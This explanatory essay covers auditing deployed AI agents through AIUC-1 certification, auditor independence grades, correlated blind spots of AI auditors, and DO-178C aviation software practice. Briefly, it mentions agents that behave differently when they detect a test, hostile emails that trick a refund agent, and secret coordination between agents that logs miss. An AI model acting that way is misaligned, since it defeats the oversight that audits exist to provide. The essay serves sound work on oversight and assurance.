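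The auditor can make the test harder to distinguish from live use by using real customer emails with the names changed, keeping the live agent's instructions and tools, and avoiding implausible bait such as a $50,000 refund for a lamp. The auditor can also compare the failure rate in the test with the rate in the payment records. A much higher rate in live use would show that the test was too easy or that the agent had behaved differently in it. Testing the refund tool directly avoids this problem, because its code compares the requested amount with the approved one in the same way whether or not the model detects a test.

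## Who should carry out the audit, and what is a certificate worth?

The auditor has to choose the attack emails, read the logs and decide whether each item passes. The engineer who built the refund agent knows it best but has the most reason to overlook its faults. An outside firm has less reason to overlook them, but it depends on the shop for access and usually for its fee.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the US startup behind the AIUC-1 standard, sent the Financial Stability Board a *Response to Consultation* in July 2026 that proposes one way for financial institutions to divide the work. The team that runs the agent would first present its controls and tests. A separate team would challenge them, and internal audit would then check whether the controls are well designed and working. An outside assessor would join when the institution lacks the independence,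 skill or access to do this itself. A small online shop probably has no internal audit department, so an outsider would do most of the checking.

AIUC sells that kind of outside checking and discloses its commercial interest. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million in funding, and Fortune (2025) described its goal as building insurance, audits and certification for AI agents together.

### What AIUC-1 requires

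AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent in use. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another |
| B. Security | 10 | Have third parties test resistance to hostile input |
| C. Safety | 12 | Test the agent before deployment |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
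| E. Accountability | 15 | Log what the agent does |
| F. Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. Early in 2026 AIUC merged two requirements into others and retired their numbers, so anyone reading a certificate needs to know which release the auditor used.

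AIUC makes some requirements mandatory and others optional. Within each requirement, it also separates core controls ("shoulds") from supplemental ones ("mays"). The core controls in requirement D003, on unsafe tool calls, are checking each call before it runs, capping transactions, and logging. Human approval of sensitive operations is only supplemental. AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as its worked example, and lists human approval as evidence only where the organisation has selected that control. An agent with good spending caps could therefore earn a certificate without the approval gate that the shop relies on. Flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007) and letting users stop the agent (C009) are optional requirements, though a buyer might take both for granted.

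### One requirement, from text to evidence

Under requirement D004, an organisation must appoint outside experts to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. The tests cover unauthorised actions, access to restricted information, and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of the requirement on the framework comparison site myctrl.tools, marks it as mandatory. The typical evidence it lists is a report with the risks tested, the method and findings, and a record of repairs with deadlines. The organisation should also keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence.

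At the shop, a tester might try to make the refund agent pay a stranger's card, open another customer's orders, or grant a refund that the policy forbids. Suppose three of 400 attempts succeed, the shop fixes the fault within two weeks, and a retest finds no more failures. A report of the tests, the fix, and the retest would contain everything in the evidence field.

A report of 30 failures with a repair plan would satisfy the published text, which specifies a frequency and a type of evidence but no limit on the failure rate and no minimum number of attempts. In AIUC's refund example, the test report records the acceptance criteria, and the organisation that deploys the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The certificate alone doesn't show what counted as a pass, so a buyer has to read the report.

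The amount of testing needed also depends on how a requirement is worded. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society domains. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a post by the AI security company Mindgard, describes adversarial testing as essential in the safety domain. The July text partly supports both views. Three of the safety requirements call for quarterly outside tests, but both society requirements let an organisation "implement or document" its guardrails.

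### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the audit firms, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as an audit of "operational controls", meaning governance, policies, processes and the controls themselves. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. It compiles the evidence, writes the final audit report and sends it to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

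Another problem is that AIUC tests agents it has just helped to fix. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, says certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC staff look for gaps and help the client close them, then AIUC tests the agent, and the audit follows. Schellman stresses that it works only as an assessor and never as a consultant, but that protects only its own part of the process. AIUC still has a reason not to find that the fixes it helped to make have failed, and it may test mainly for weaknesses it already knows about.

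Zeltser considers the combination of roles the most important question about AIUC-1, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. A certifier that fails many applicants risks losing both their fees and their insurance business. Zeltser sees the closest precedent in credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that grade them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, this helped push ratings too high. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser points out that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already hurt the credibility of SOC 2, an established report on a service company's general controls.

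AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly suffer losses on certified agents. The notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from AIUC and Schellman, call this having "skin in the game". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related argument for requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, since insurers would then risk their own capital on their risk assessments.

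The reply has some force, but how much depends on who pays the claims. If a partner insurer pays them and AIUC earns a commission, AIUC loses little from a bad certificate beyond some future business. Even a certifier that pays every claim can profit from passing a weak agent. Suppose, using invented figures, that certifying and insuring one brings in $50,000 a year and raises the annual chance of a $2 million claim by one percentage point. The expected cost is $20,000 a year, so the certifier gains an average of $30,000 a year by passing the agent.

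Insurance also gives the certifier no reason to care about losses that the policy excludes. If the shop's policy had a $10,000 deductible, an attacker could get 100 refunds of $96 without costing the insurer anything. The best evidence for the founders' reply would be a comparison of losses between certified agents and similar uncertified ones.

Zeltser also objects that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority, whereas SOC 2 is governed by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body. That may be changing. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations announced a joint certification in October 2026, covering business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA could act as an outside check if it can overrule AIUC on the standard or on accreditation.

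### What to check on a certificate

Suppose the shop licenses its refund agent to a second retailer and shows that retailer a certificate. The retailer should check the following, most of which Zeltser also recommends.

| Check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| **Agent** | The audit covered the part that answers questions but not the part that pays refunds. |
| **Versions** | The supplier has since replaced the model, or the auditor used an older release of AIUC-1. |
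| **Tools and permissions** | The retailer plans to add a tool for changing orders, which the audited agent didn't have. |
| **Data flows** | The retailer's customer records will pass through a system outside the audit. |
| **Dates** | The certificate reflects an annual audit, and the latest quarterly retest found new failures. |
| **Controls and findings** | The shop didn't select human approval, or it hasn't finished a repair. |

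The first check is necessary because, according to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify. In its July submission, AIUC proposed definitions of "AI agent" and "operating envelope" for the Financial Stability Board's glossary. It defines an operating envelope as the tasks, data, tools, limits and approval rules within which an agent may run. The retailer could answer most of its questions from a certificate with a full operating envelope attached.

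Even if every detail matches, the retailer has to check its own installation. If it raises the approval threshold from $100 to $1,000, the audit of the shop's version no longer covers the riskiest payments. AIUC likewise states that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. The certificate is still useful to the retailer, because someone outside the shop has tested controls that a general security audit would probably have skipped.

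### Three kinds of independence

A buyer also needs to know how independent the auditor was. Professional codes usually classify an auditor as either independent or not, based on personal and financial ties. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence without detection.

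| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology do they share? | Who could alter the evidence undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator, the host or the provider |
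| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that fabricates a record before logging it |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI components, and the auditor obtains data separately | Someone who breaks the secure hardware that vouches for the records |

The lowest of the three grades is the overall grade:

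*overall grade = min(control, technology, evidence)*

Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this weakest-link rule by arguing that someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weakness: a compliant auditor, a blind spot that auditor and agent share, or a record that somebody can rewrite. For example, if a regulator appoints an auditor (grade 3) who uses the agent's own model (grade 0) to read the agent's own reports (grade 0), the audit gets a 0, even though the average grade is 1.

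Existing rules on auditor independence mostly address who controls the auditor. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its definition of an independent auditor doesn't mention shared technology or the integrity of evidence. The EU's AI Act distinguishes internal checks from assessment by an outside body, but it doesn't address either issue. Yet auditors increasingly use AI themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review of the six largest UK audit firms in which the regulator found no formal monitoring of how automated tools affected audit quality.

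Under the proposal, the technology grade also can't exceed 1 if either side withholds details of its technology. An AIUC-1 certificate would therefore get an overall grade of at most 1 unless the vendor and AIUC disclosed which models and tools they used. Even with full disclosure, the overall grade couldn't exceed 2, because the vendor pays for the audit.

### When the auditor and the agent miss the same attack

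Shared technology matters because two systems built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots. Let *a* be the probability that the agent misses a fault, *b* the probability that an AI auditor misses it, and *ρ* (rho) the correlation between their misses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Then

*P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))*

Suppose the refund agent and the auditor each fail to recognise 10% of hostile emails, and 1,000 such emails arrive. If their misses are uncorrelated, about 10 emails get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the number rises to 55. With a correlation of 1, it is 100, and the auditor catches none of the emails the agent missed.

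Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If *n* auditors' misses have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they are worth

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, this figure never exceeds two, however many auditors the shop hires. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine language models from seven model families, used as judges, that together were worth roughly two independent votes. By the formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges scored generated text, so the correlation among AI auditors could be different.

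Engineers met the same problem long before language models. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program, all written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. An auditor who shares no technology with the refund agent may therefore still miss the same cleverly worded email.

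Reliability engineers summarise the problem with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Part 6 of the international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating it in safety-related electronic systems. Engineers award points for defences such as physical separation and diverse design, and a higher total gives a lower beta factor. Unlike an audit checklist, this one produces a number for use in a further calculation. The standard gives an expected range of about 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate a beta factor of about 0.46 for the nine AI judges, assuming that each misses 10% of faults.

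Nobody has a comparable scoring table for AI auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that no one can yet estimate how often shared components cause joint failures, so they assumed values and calculated the results.

### Where the 5.9% comes from

In the paper's most prominent scenario, which appears in its abstract, a company's internal audit team checks a purchasing agent using a second agent from the same model family and the provider's ordinary logs. The paper assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a common cause, and that the team reports 60% of what the second agent finds.

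If the first agent missed 1,000 faults, the second agent also misses the 900 with a common cause and catches about 99 of the other 100. The team reports 60% of those 99, or about 59 faults, which is 5.9% of the original 1,000.

This figure applies to a hidden instruction in a supplier's note and to a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The corresponding figure is zero for an operator who rewrites the log and for secret coordination between the two agents, because the model assumes that ordinary logs contain no evidence of either.

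The 5.9% is a model estimate and hasn't been measured in a real audit. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the common-cause share from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the estimate ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors would find on their own. For example, an employee who compared the refund agent's payments with its approvals could catch faults that both agents had missed.

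Someone choosing an auditor can learn more by comparing two other scenarios. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family, with records that reveal tampering, finds 8.9% of faults in the worst category. An internal team with different technology and the strongest records finds 51.6%, or 30.6% if the different technology is assumed to help less. In this model, at least, hiring an outside auditor achieves little if the auditor has the same blind spots.

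The same results show that the weakest-link rule can give a higher overall grade to an audit that surfaces less in the worst category. The internal team's audit has grades of 1, 3 and 3, so it gets an overall 1. An audit with grades of 2, 2 and 2 gets an overall 2 but surfaces only 45.8% in the worst category, less than the internal team's original 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, with the minimum as a summary. Buyers should also ask for all three.

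### Choosing auditors item by item

The shop doesn't need the same auditor for every item. An ordinary script can reconcile payments with approvals, and anyone who runs it on the same files with the same pass criterion will get the same answer. An employee who neither approves refunds nor administers the approval service could run it, and an outsider could repeat the check later.

The results of attack tests depend much more on who runs them. A tester who wants the agent to pass can send weak attacks, and a reader of the report may not notice. The shop should use an outside tester for these tests, ideally one who has no part in repairing the agent and no stake in whether it is certified. If the tester uses a language model to write attacks or judge results, that model should come from a different family than the refund agent's.

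Insiders and outsiders each have an advantage in interviews. An insider knows whom to ask about shared passwords, but a finance employee may speak more freely to someone who doesn't report to the same manager.

### Auditing the model's supplier

None of these auditors can inspect the supplier's model or its internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit provides. Two of its many co-authors work for AIUC.

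At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess one system. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

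These levels combine how deep the auditor's access is, how broad the audit is and how much the auditor trusts the company. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep access separate from the integrity of evidence, because an auditor can see everything and still be reading altered records. If a supplier could have rewritten its logs, they get an evidence grade of only 1, even when the auditor has full access to them. The top assurance level addresses the risk of altered records, but a buyer comparing audits at lower levels would learn more from a separate evidence grade.

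Brundage and colleagues ask for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Under AIUC-1, the company that sells the certificates controls accreditation.

They also propose that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. If the refund agent's supplier changed its model, the shop would learn that the supplier's audit no longer applied, instead of relying on it until the next annual review. Even a current audit of the supplier wouldn't cover the shop's own instructions, tools or approval service.

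## How do aviation software auditors use checklists?

Manufacturers normally follow the standard DO-178C to get approval for software on an aircraft. RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards, published the first version in 1982 and the current one in December 2011. The standard sets objectives, one of which is that the finished program complies with its requirements. The manufacturer has to show evidence for every objective that applies to its software, so an objective works much like the statement in an audit item.

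The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that software meets its rules. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that approval covers a complete aircraft or engine, never the software alone.

### How the severity of a failure sets the level

Before anyone applies DO-178C, a separate safety assessment determines what could happen if each system on the aircraft failed. A catastrophic failure would prevent continued safe flight and landing, while a minor one might add slightly to the crew's work. The worst failure the software could cause determines its level, from A to E. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software for certification, matches the levels to the five severities in the second column below.

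| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B | Review objectives in DO-178C that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 16 of 31 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 7 of 31 |
| C | Major | 57 | None |
| D | Minor | 28 | None |
| E | No effect | None | None |

The third column is Rushby's count for DO-178B, the 1992 edition, which DO-178C updated but did not rewrite. The fourth comes from AdaCore's *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews* (2024). Independence here means that someone other than an item's developer reviews it, and a software tool can also count as the reviewer. A reviewer from the same company as the developer can meet DO-178C's requirement, but would score at most 1 out of 3 for control on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose for AI auditors.

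FAA guidance also gives target probabilities. A catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Rushby gives one derivation of this figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failures to prevent. For none of them to be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each must occur less than once in 10 million × 100 hours, which is a billion.

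Nobody can show a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing. By the rule for trials with no failures, *p ≈ 3/n*, a manufacturer would have to run the software for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Auditors instead check how carefully the developers specified, built and verified the software, and they check more at the higher levels.

Rushby points out a gap in this reasoning. The levels correspond to failure rates, but the objectives concern correctness, and it isn't obvious how more evidence of correctness makes failures rarer. One proposed explanation uses the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Since perfect software can't fail,

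*expected failure rate = P(imperfect) × failure rate if imperfect*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and that imperfect software of this kind fails once in a million hours. The expected rate is then one failure in a billion hours. On this account, the extra work at Level A reduces the chance that the software is imperfect. But that chance is a subjective judgment, so the explanation gives the levels a coherent rationale without showing that they achieve their targets.

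### Objectives, activities and evidence

An annex to DO-178C summarises the objectives in ten tables, A-1 to A-10. For each objective, they list the activity that should satisfy it, the levels at which it applies and the record that should contain the evidence. The examples below are simplified. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough to write code from.

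| Objective | Activity | Evidence | Applies at |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements comply with the system's requirements | Review or analysis | Verification results | A to D |
| High-level requirements are verifiable | Review or analysis | Verification results | A to C |
| High-level requirements are compatible with the target computer | Review or analysis | Verification results | A and B |
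| The finished program complies with the high-level requirements | Tests based on the requirements | Test cases, verification results and trace data | A to D |
| The tests exercise every condition in the code's decisions | Coverage analysis | Verification results | A |

A manufacturer can propose a different activity, but it still has to satisfy the objective. An auditor of agents could separate objectives from activities in the same way. The shop might use either tests or a mathematical proof to show that its refund tool refuses used approvals, and the checklist item would stay the same.

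According to DO-178C, a review of aviation software may be an inspection "guided by a checklist or similar aid". In a post, AdaCore counts 31 objectives for reviews and analyses, and estimates that a team using ordinary methods would meet 29 of them by review. AdaCore sells tools that replace reviews with analyses, so it has an interest in making the manual work look heavy. The post also repeats the standard's distinction between a review, which is a qualitative judgment, and an analysis, which gives the same result each time.

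### One requirement from text to test

AdaCore's post includes a sample requirement short enough to follow through all these records. If an input current stays below 20 amperes for more than 10 milliseconds, the software must set an output to ACTIVE. Suppose the output is a warning light for a fuel pump. That detail and the rest of the example are invented.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| System requirement S-7 | Warn the crew when the pump loses power. |
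| High-level requirement H-31 | If the current stays below 20 A for more than 10 ms, set the warning to ACTIVE. |
| Low-level requirement L-31.2 | At each reading, compare the current with 20 A and the low-current timer with 10 ms. |
| Source code | *if current < 20 and timer > 10 then warning = ACTIVE, else warning = INACTIVE* |
| Test T1 | 15 A for 15 ms. Result: ACTIVE |
| Test T2 | 15 A for 5 ms. Result: INACTIVE |
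| Test T3 | 15 A for 15 ms, then 25 A. Result: ACTIVE, then INACTIVE |
| Coverage | Both conditions exercised |

Each record lists the identifiers of the records it came from, so a reviewer can trace them in either direction. A reviewer working down from S-7 would notice a requirement that nobody had implemented or tested, and one working up from the code would notice a function with no matching requirement.

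The last row covers modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion that DO-178C applies at Level A. For every condition in a decision, the tests must show that changing that condition alone changes the outcome. T1 and T2 do this for the timer, and T1 and T3 do it for the current. The second pair works because the code resets the timer only after the comparison, so the timer is still at 15 ms at the first reading of 25 A.

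T3 also exposes a gap, because H-31 specifies when the warning comes on but not when it goes off. The tester therefore can't predict the result from the requirements, and the programmer alone decided when the warning goes off by writing the "else" branch. The developers now have to add a requirement for this. Because it doesn't follow from S-7, it is a derived requirement, and DO-178C requires them to send it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, who might well object, since a warning that disappears at once could hide an intermittent fault.

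Testers write their tests from the requirements but measure modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. Rushby describes this check on the requirements as one of MC/DC's less obvious benefits. The same procedure finds code that no test based on a requirement can reach.

Full coverage doesn't rule out errors. If the programmer had typed 22 instead of 20, all three tests would still have passed with full coverage. Finding the mistake would take a test at 21 A or a reviewer who compared the code with L-31.2.

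### The four reviews

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), also known as Order 8110.49, sets out four reviews, which engineers call "stages of involvement".

| Review | Usual timing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Most plans and standards are complete, and the company has reviewed them | Plans for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance |
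| 2. Development | At least half of the requirements, design and code are complete and reviewed | Requirements, design description, source code, problem reports |
| 3. Verification | At least half of the verification and test data are complete and reviewed | Test cases, results, coverage, the record of the test environment |
| 4. Final | The final build exists, and verification is complete | The index of the exact configuration, the summary of work done, remaining problem reports |

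The early reviews are meant to catch faults that are hard to repair later. If a company plans a test method that can't satisfy an objective, a reviewer who notices at the first stage saves the company from repeating years of work. The order doesn't require all four reviews for every project, and it allows companies and reviewers to combine them.

Reviewers work mainly by sampling, so they might choose a few system requirements and follow each one through to its test results, as in the fuel pump example. The order calls for a team with at least one person who knows software engineering, configuration management and quality assurance, and one who knows the system's safety assessment. A reviewer who knows only the software could confirm that H-31 works without noticing that the warning vanishes too soon.

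The 2003 order also has a scoring sheet for deciding how closely the FAA should be involved. It covers 25 criteria, including the developer's experience with the standard, the novelty of the design and the rate of past software problems. A Level A project scoring below 130 gets high involvement, with at least two visits recommended. Above 130, involvement drops to medium, with at least one visit. A Level D project usually gets no visits. The score affects how much the FAA examines, but not whether the software passes. Budgets also affect the decision, and the FAA acknowledges that its staff may not be able to take on several high-involvement projects at once.

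In practice, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the reviewing, with FAA approval as Designated Engineering Representatives. Rushby notes that this looks like a conflict of interest. The argument for it is that these engineers know their own systems better than an outsider could, and that there are more of them than outside reviewers. An online shop could similarly appoint an employee to check its refund agent, but it has no regulator to approve the employee or withdraw the approval.

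### Questions for the reviewer

In 1998, the FAA released *Conducting Software Reviews Prior to Certification*, a guide for reviewers known as the Job Aid. It lists activities for each of the four stages, with questions to help the reviewer carry them out. The *Handbook for Object-Oriented Technology in Aviation (OOTiA)* (2004) reports that the FAA updated the Job Aid in 2003 to reflect lessons learned. The handbook, a draft that isn't FAA policy, adds questions in a similar format for object-oriented programs.

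| Question | Stage | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| "How are derived requirements addressed and tracked?" | Planning | A procedure in the development plan for recording them and sending them to the safety assessors |
| "Have memory leaks been addressed?" | Verification | Test results in which memory use stays within its limit over a long run |
| "Have all items from previous reviews been addressed?" | Final | The earlier review reports, matched with the response to each item |

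The first question is more useful to an auditor than the second. A developer can answer "yes" to the second without showing anything, but has to describe a procedure to answer the first, and the reviewer can then check whether the engineers follow it.

Each of the three questions cites the DO-178B objectives it serves, but none has a pass criterion. A poor answer is therefore a reason to look further, and the software fails only if the reviewer can name an objective that the evidence doesn't satisfy. Reviewers can add or skip questions without changing the standard. The handbook warns that its questions don't cover everything and that some won't apply to a given project. By contrast, each "Verify that" statement in OWASP's AISVS is itself the requirement, so an auditor who skips one leaves a gap in the audit.

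Private firms also write checklists for the documents that manufacturers submit. The *Plan for Software Aspects of Certification Document Review Checklist* (2023) is for colleagues who review the certification plan, in which a manufacturer explains how it will comply. Every item has a DO-178C clause number, marks for the levels and supplements it applies to, and a space for "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The first two items apply at all four levels from A to D and cover the plan's overviews of the system (clause 11.1.a) and the software (11.1.b). The third covers certification matters (11.1.c), including the proposed level of each function and a summary of why that level is right.

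The clause numbers let a reviewer who doubts an item look up its source. But the items only check whether the plan contains certain passages. A plan that assigned Level C to a function that should be Level A would still get a "yes" on the third item if it included a reason, however bad. That item also combines four topics in one answer, the same problem as in the compound requirement on credentials in the AISVS draft. The checklist can catch an incomplete plan before the FAA sees it, but someone has to read the safety assessment to judge whether the levels are right.

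### How findings are classed and closed

The 2003 order divides what reviewers report into findings and observations. A finding is a failure to show compliance with one or more objectives, so the burden of proof is on the manufacturer, as it is on the shop in an audit of the refund agent. The developers of the pump warning would receive a finding if they had no test for H-31. An observation is a possible improvement to the way the company works, which the company can decline to make without losing approval. An example would be a reviewer noting that the developers kept their trace records in a spreadsheet that was slow to search.

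For each review, the team records the name, version and date of every document it read, along with how it reached each finding and why the objective was not satisfied. The FAA wants enough detail for someone to reconstruct the reasoning years later. The team presents its results in a closing meeting, where the company may respond at once or ask for several days to do so. A written report follows within six weeks. Technical disputes that the two sides must settle before certification go into separate "issue papers".

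At the final review, the team checks that the company has addressed all action items and software problem reports. Some reports may stay open. AdaCore mentions separate FAA guidance on managing these, and the handbook's questions for the final stage include whether any open report points to a safety problem. An auditor of the refund agent could do the same. A misspelled word in the agent's replies shouldn't delay a certificate, but the shop should have to list it and explain why it is harmless.

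### Why the FAA cut its review material

In *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), Change 2 to Order 8110.49, the FAA deleted the detailed account of the four reviews, including the lists of data for each stage and the instructions for running a review and recording its results. It said this was to allow flexibility. The FAA also removed the chapter on determining its own involvement, to align the order with a newer policy on managing risk, but kept the scoring worksheets in an appendix. It deleted the definition of an observation as well.

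The FAA revised the order again in March 2018. The new version, *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49A), omits twelve more chapters, on subjects such as software tools, changes to old systems and problem reporting. The FAA said that other guidance now covered some of these subjects, and that keeping two versions risked duplication or conflict. Reviewers now decide the scope and number of reviews, "if any", based on factors that include the software level, the novelty of the design and the applicant's experience.

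The cuts affected the FAA's instructions to its reviewers, but the objectives in DO-178C, the use of sampling, and the practice of tracing requirements to test results did not change. The FAA also gave no sign that the detailed procedure had failed to find faults, so the change is poor evidence against checklists in general. Engineers have kept the old vocabulary too. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, still describes the third stage of involvement as a verification review in *DO-178C* (2022).

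Flexibility makes audits harder to compare. Under the 2003 order, a reader who knew that a project had passed its second review could look up what the reviewers should have examined, but under the 2018 order, the reader would need that project's plan.

### The safety record

*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reports that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service by 2014, and that no loss of an aircraft in passenger service had been ascribed to software failure. The software had been flying for decades, and Daniels called its record both comforting and surprising. Rushby reported a similar record in 2011. Both wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

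It is hard to tell how much the standard contributes to software safety. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that careful developers might produce both good compliance records and safe software, even if the standard did not cause the safety. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between compliance and safety either. Manufacturers have worked to several editions of the standard, some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others, and serious failures are too rare to compare. Several participants at the 2014 workshop on which the paper draws thought the best teams would still build safe software without the standard.

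Rushby lists other possible causes. Investigators study every accident, and their lessons go into later standards. Few companies make aircraft systems, and most have long experience. Passenger aircraft resemble one another, and big design changes come 10 or 20 years apart. Pilots also help. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 that pitched unexpectedly near Perth, Australia, after a unit supplying flight data failed. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally, so the event doesn't count against the software in a tally of lost aircraft.

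A more direct test would be to compare the levels, since Level A software should have fewer defects than Level B if the objectives work. Daniels found no public data on the defect rate at Level A, and cites only one comparison, by Andy German, in which automated analysis of source code found no significant difference between the two levels. This is weak evidence against the extra work at Level A, because the two levels differed in DO-178B only by a single objective and by how much independence they required, and automated analysis can't detect a wrong requirement.

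Wrong requirements seem to be the larger problem. Daniels cites a collection of computer-related incidents on commercial aircraft. In most of them, the software did exactly what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in a situation nobody had foreseen. One was the Airbus A320 overrunning the runway in Warsaw. These incidents suggest that the method is good at making code match its requirements but doesn't help when the requirements are unsafe, since a reviewer could have traced every requirement in such a system to a passing test.

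Daniels proposed an experiment to compare the levels. One team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D. A second team would verify the same program to Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A, recording the number of defects found and the effort spent at each step. This would measure how many defects the objectives uncover, though not how many accidents they prevent. A similar experiment would be fairly easy to run with an audit checklist and an AI agent with known faults planted in it.

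### The argument that nobody wrote down

DO-178C mostly omits the reasons for believing that meeting its objectives makes software safe, though the list of objectives is only as good as those reasons. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct them from the standard's text.

The main argument for Level D has two premises: the high-level requirements correctly develop the requirements that the system's designers assigned to the software, and the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. If both hold, the program does what the designers wanted. Concluding that it is also safe requires assuming that a separate safety process has already produced the right requirements. If that process overlooked a hazard, a manufacturer could follow DO-178C faithfully, implement the flawed requirements correctly, and still produce unsafe software.

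Holloway and Graydon often found no stated reason why a group of objectives in DO-178C was sufficient. At Level D, for example, reviewers check high-level requirements for compliance, for accuracy and consistency, and for traceability. Level C adds three checks and Level B adds one more. Neither the standard nor its supporting document explains why three checks are enough for Level D. The committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but its members disagreed about the reasons, especially for assigning objectives to levels.

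Under DO-178C, every record is supposed to be complete, but Holloway and Graydon found no specific objective for showing that the requirements are complete. They suspect that approval takes more effort in some cases than others partly because assessors differ in how strictly they check such points.

When a standard doesn't explain why an activity is required, it is hard to judge whether a replacement is adequate. For example, a company could propose another thorough way to test code in place of MC/DC. If the new method didn't also force developers to write detailed requirements and expose unreachable code, the company would lose two protections without noticing. Rushby therefore recommends that standards record the intent of each objective. Daniels similarly worries that an industry that doesn't know why its method works could drop the part that matters when cutting costs. The AISVS research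 wiki already records some reasons of this kind for auditors of agents.

### What the method needs from the software

The method depends on requirements that come from outside the software team. Holloway and Graydon caution that DO-178C alone would work poorly in a field where developers usually write their own requirements. The refund agent is in such a field, because the shop wrote both the refund policy and the agent's instructions, and no separate safety process checked either. A phrase such as "refund customers who have a reasonable complaint" leaves the model to decide what is reasonable. A tester could hardly derive an expected result from it, just as the tester of the pump warning could not derive one for T3.

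Aviation auditors also need a fixed version of the software. The 2018 order describes an inspection before an official test, which includes checking that the files came from a controlled library and that the version numbers in the installed unit are correct. The shop can make these checks for its refund tool and its instructions, but not for the supplier's model.

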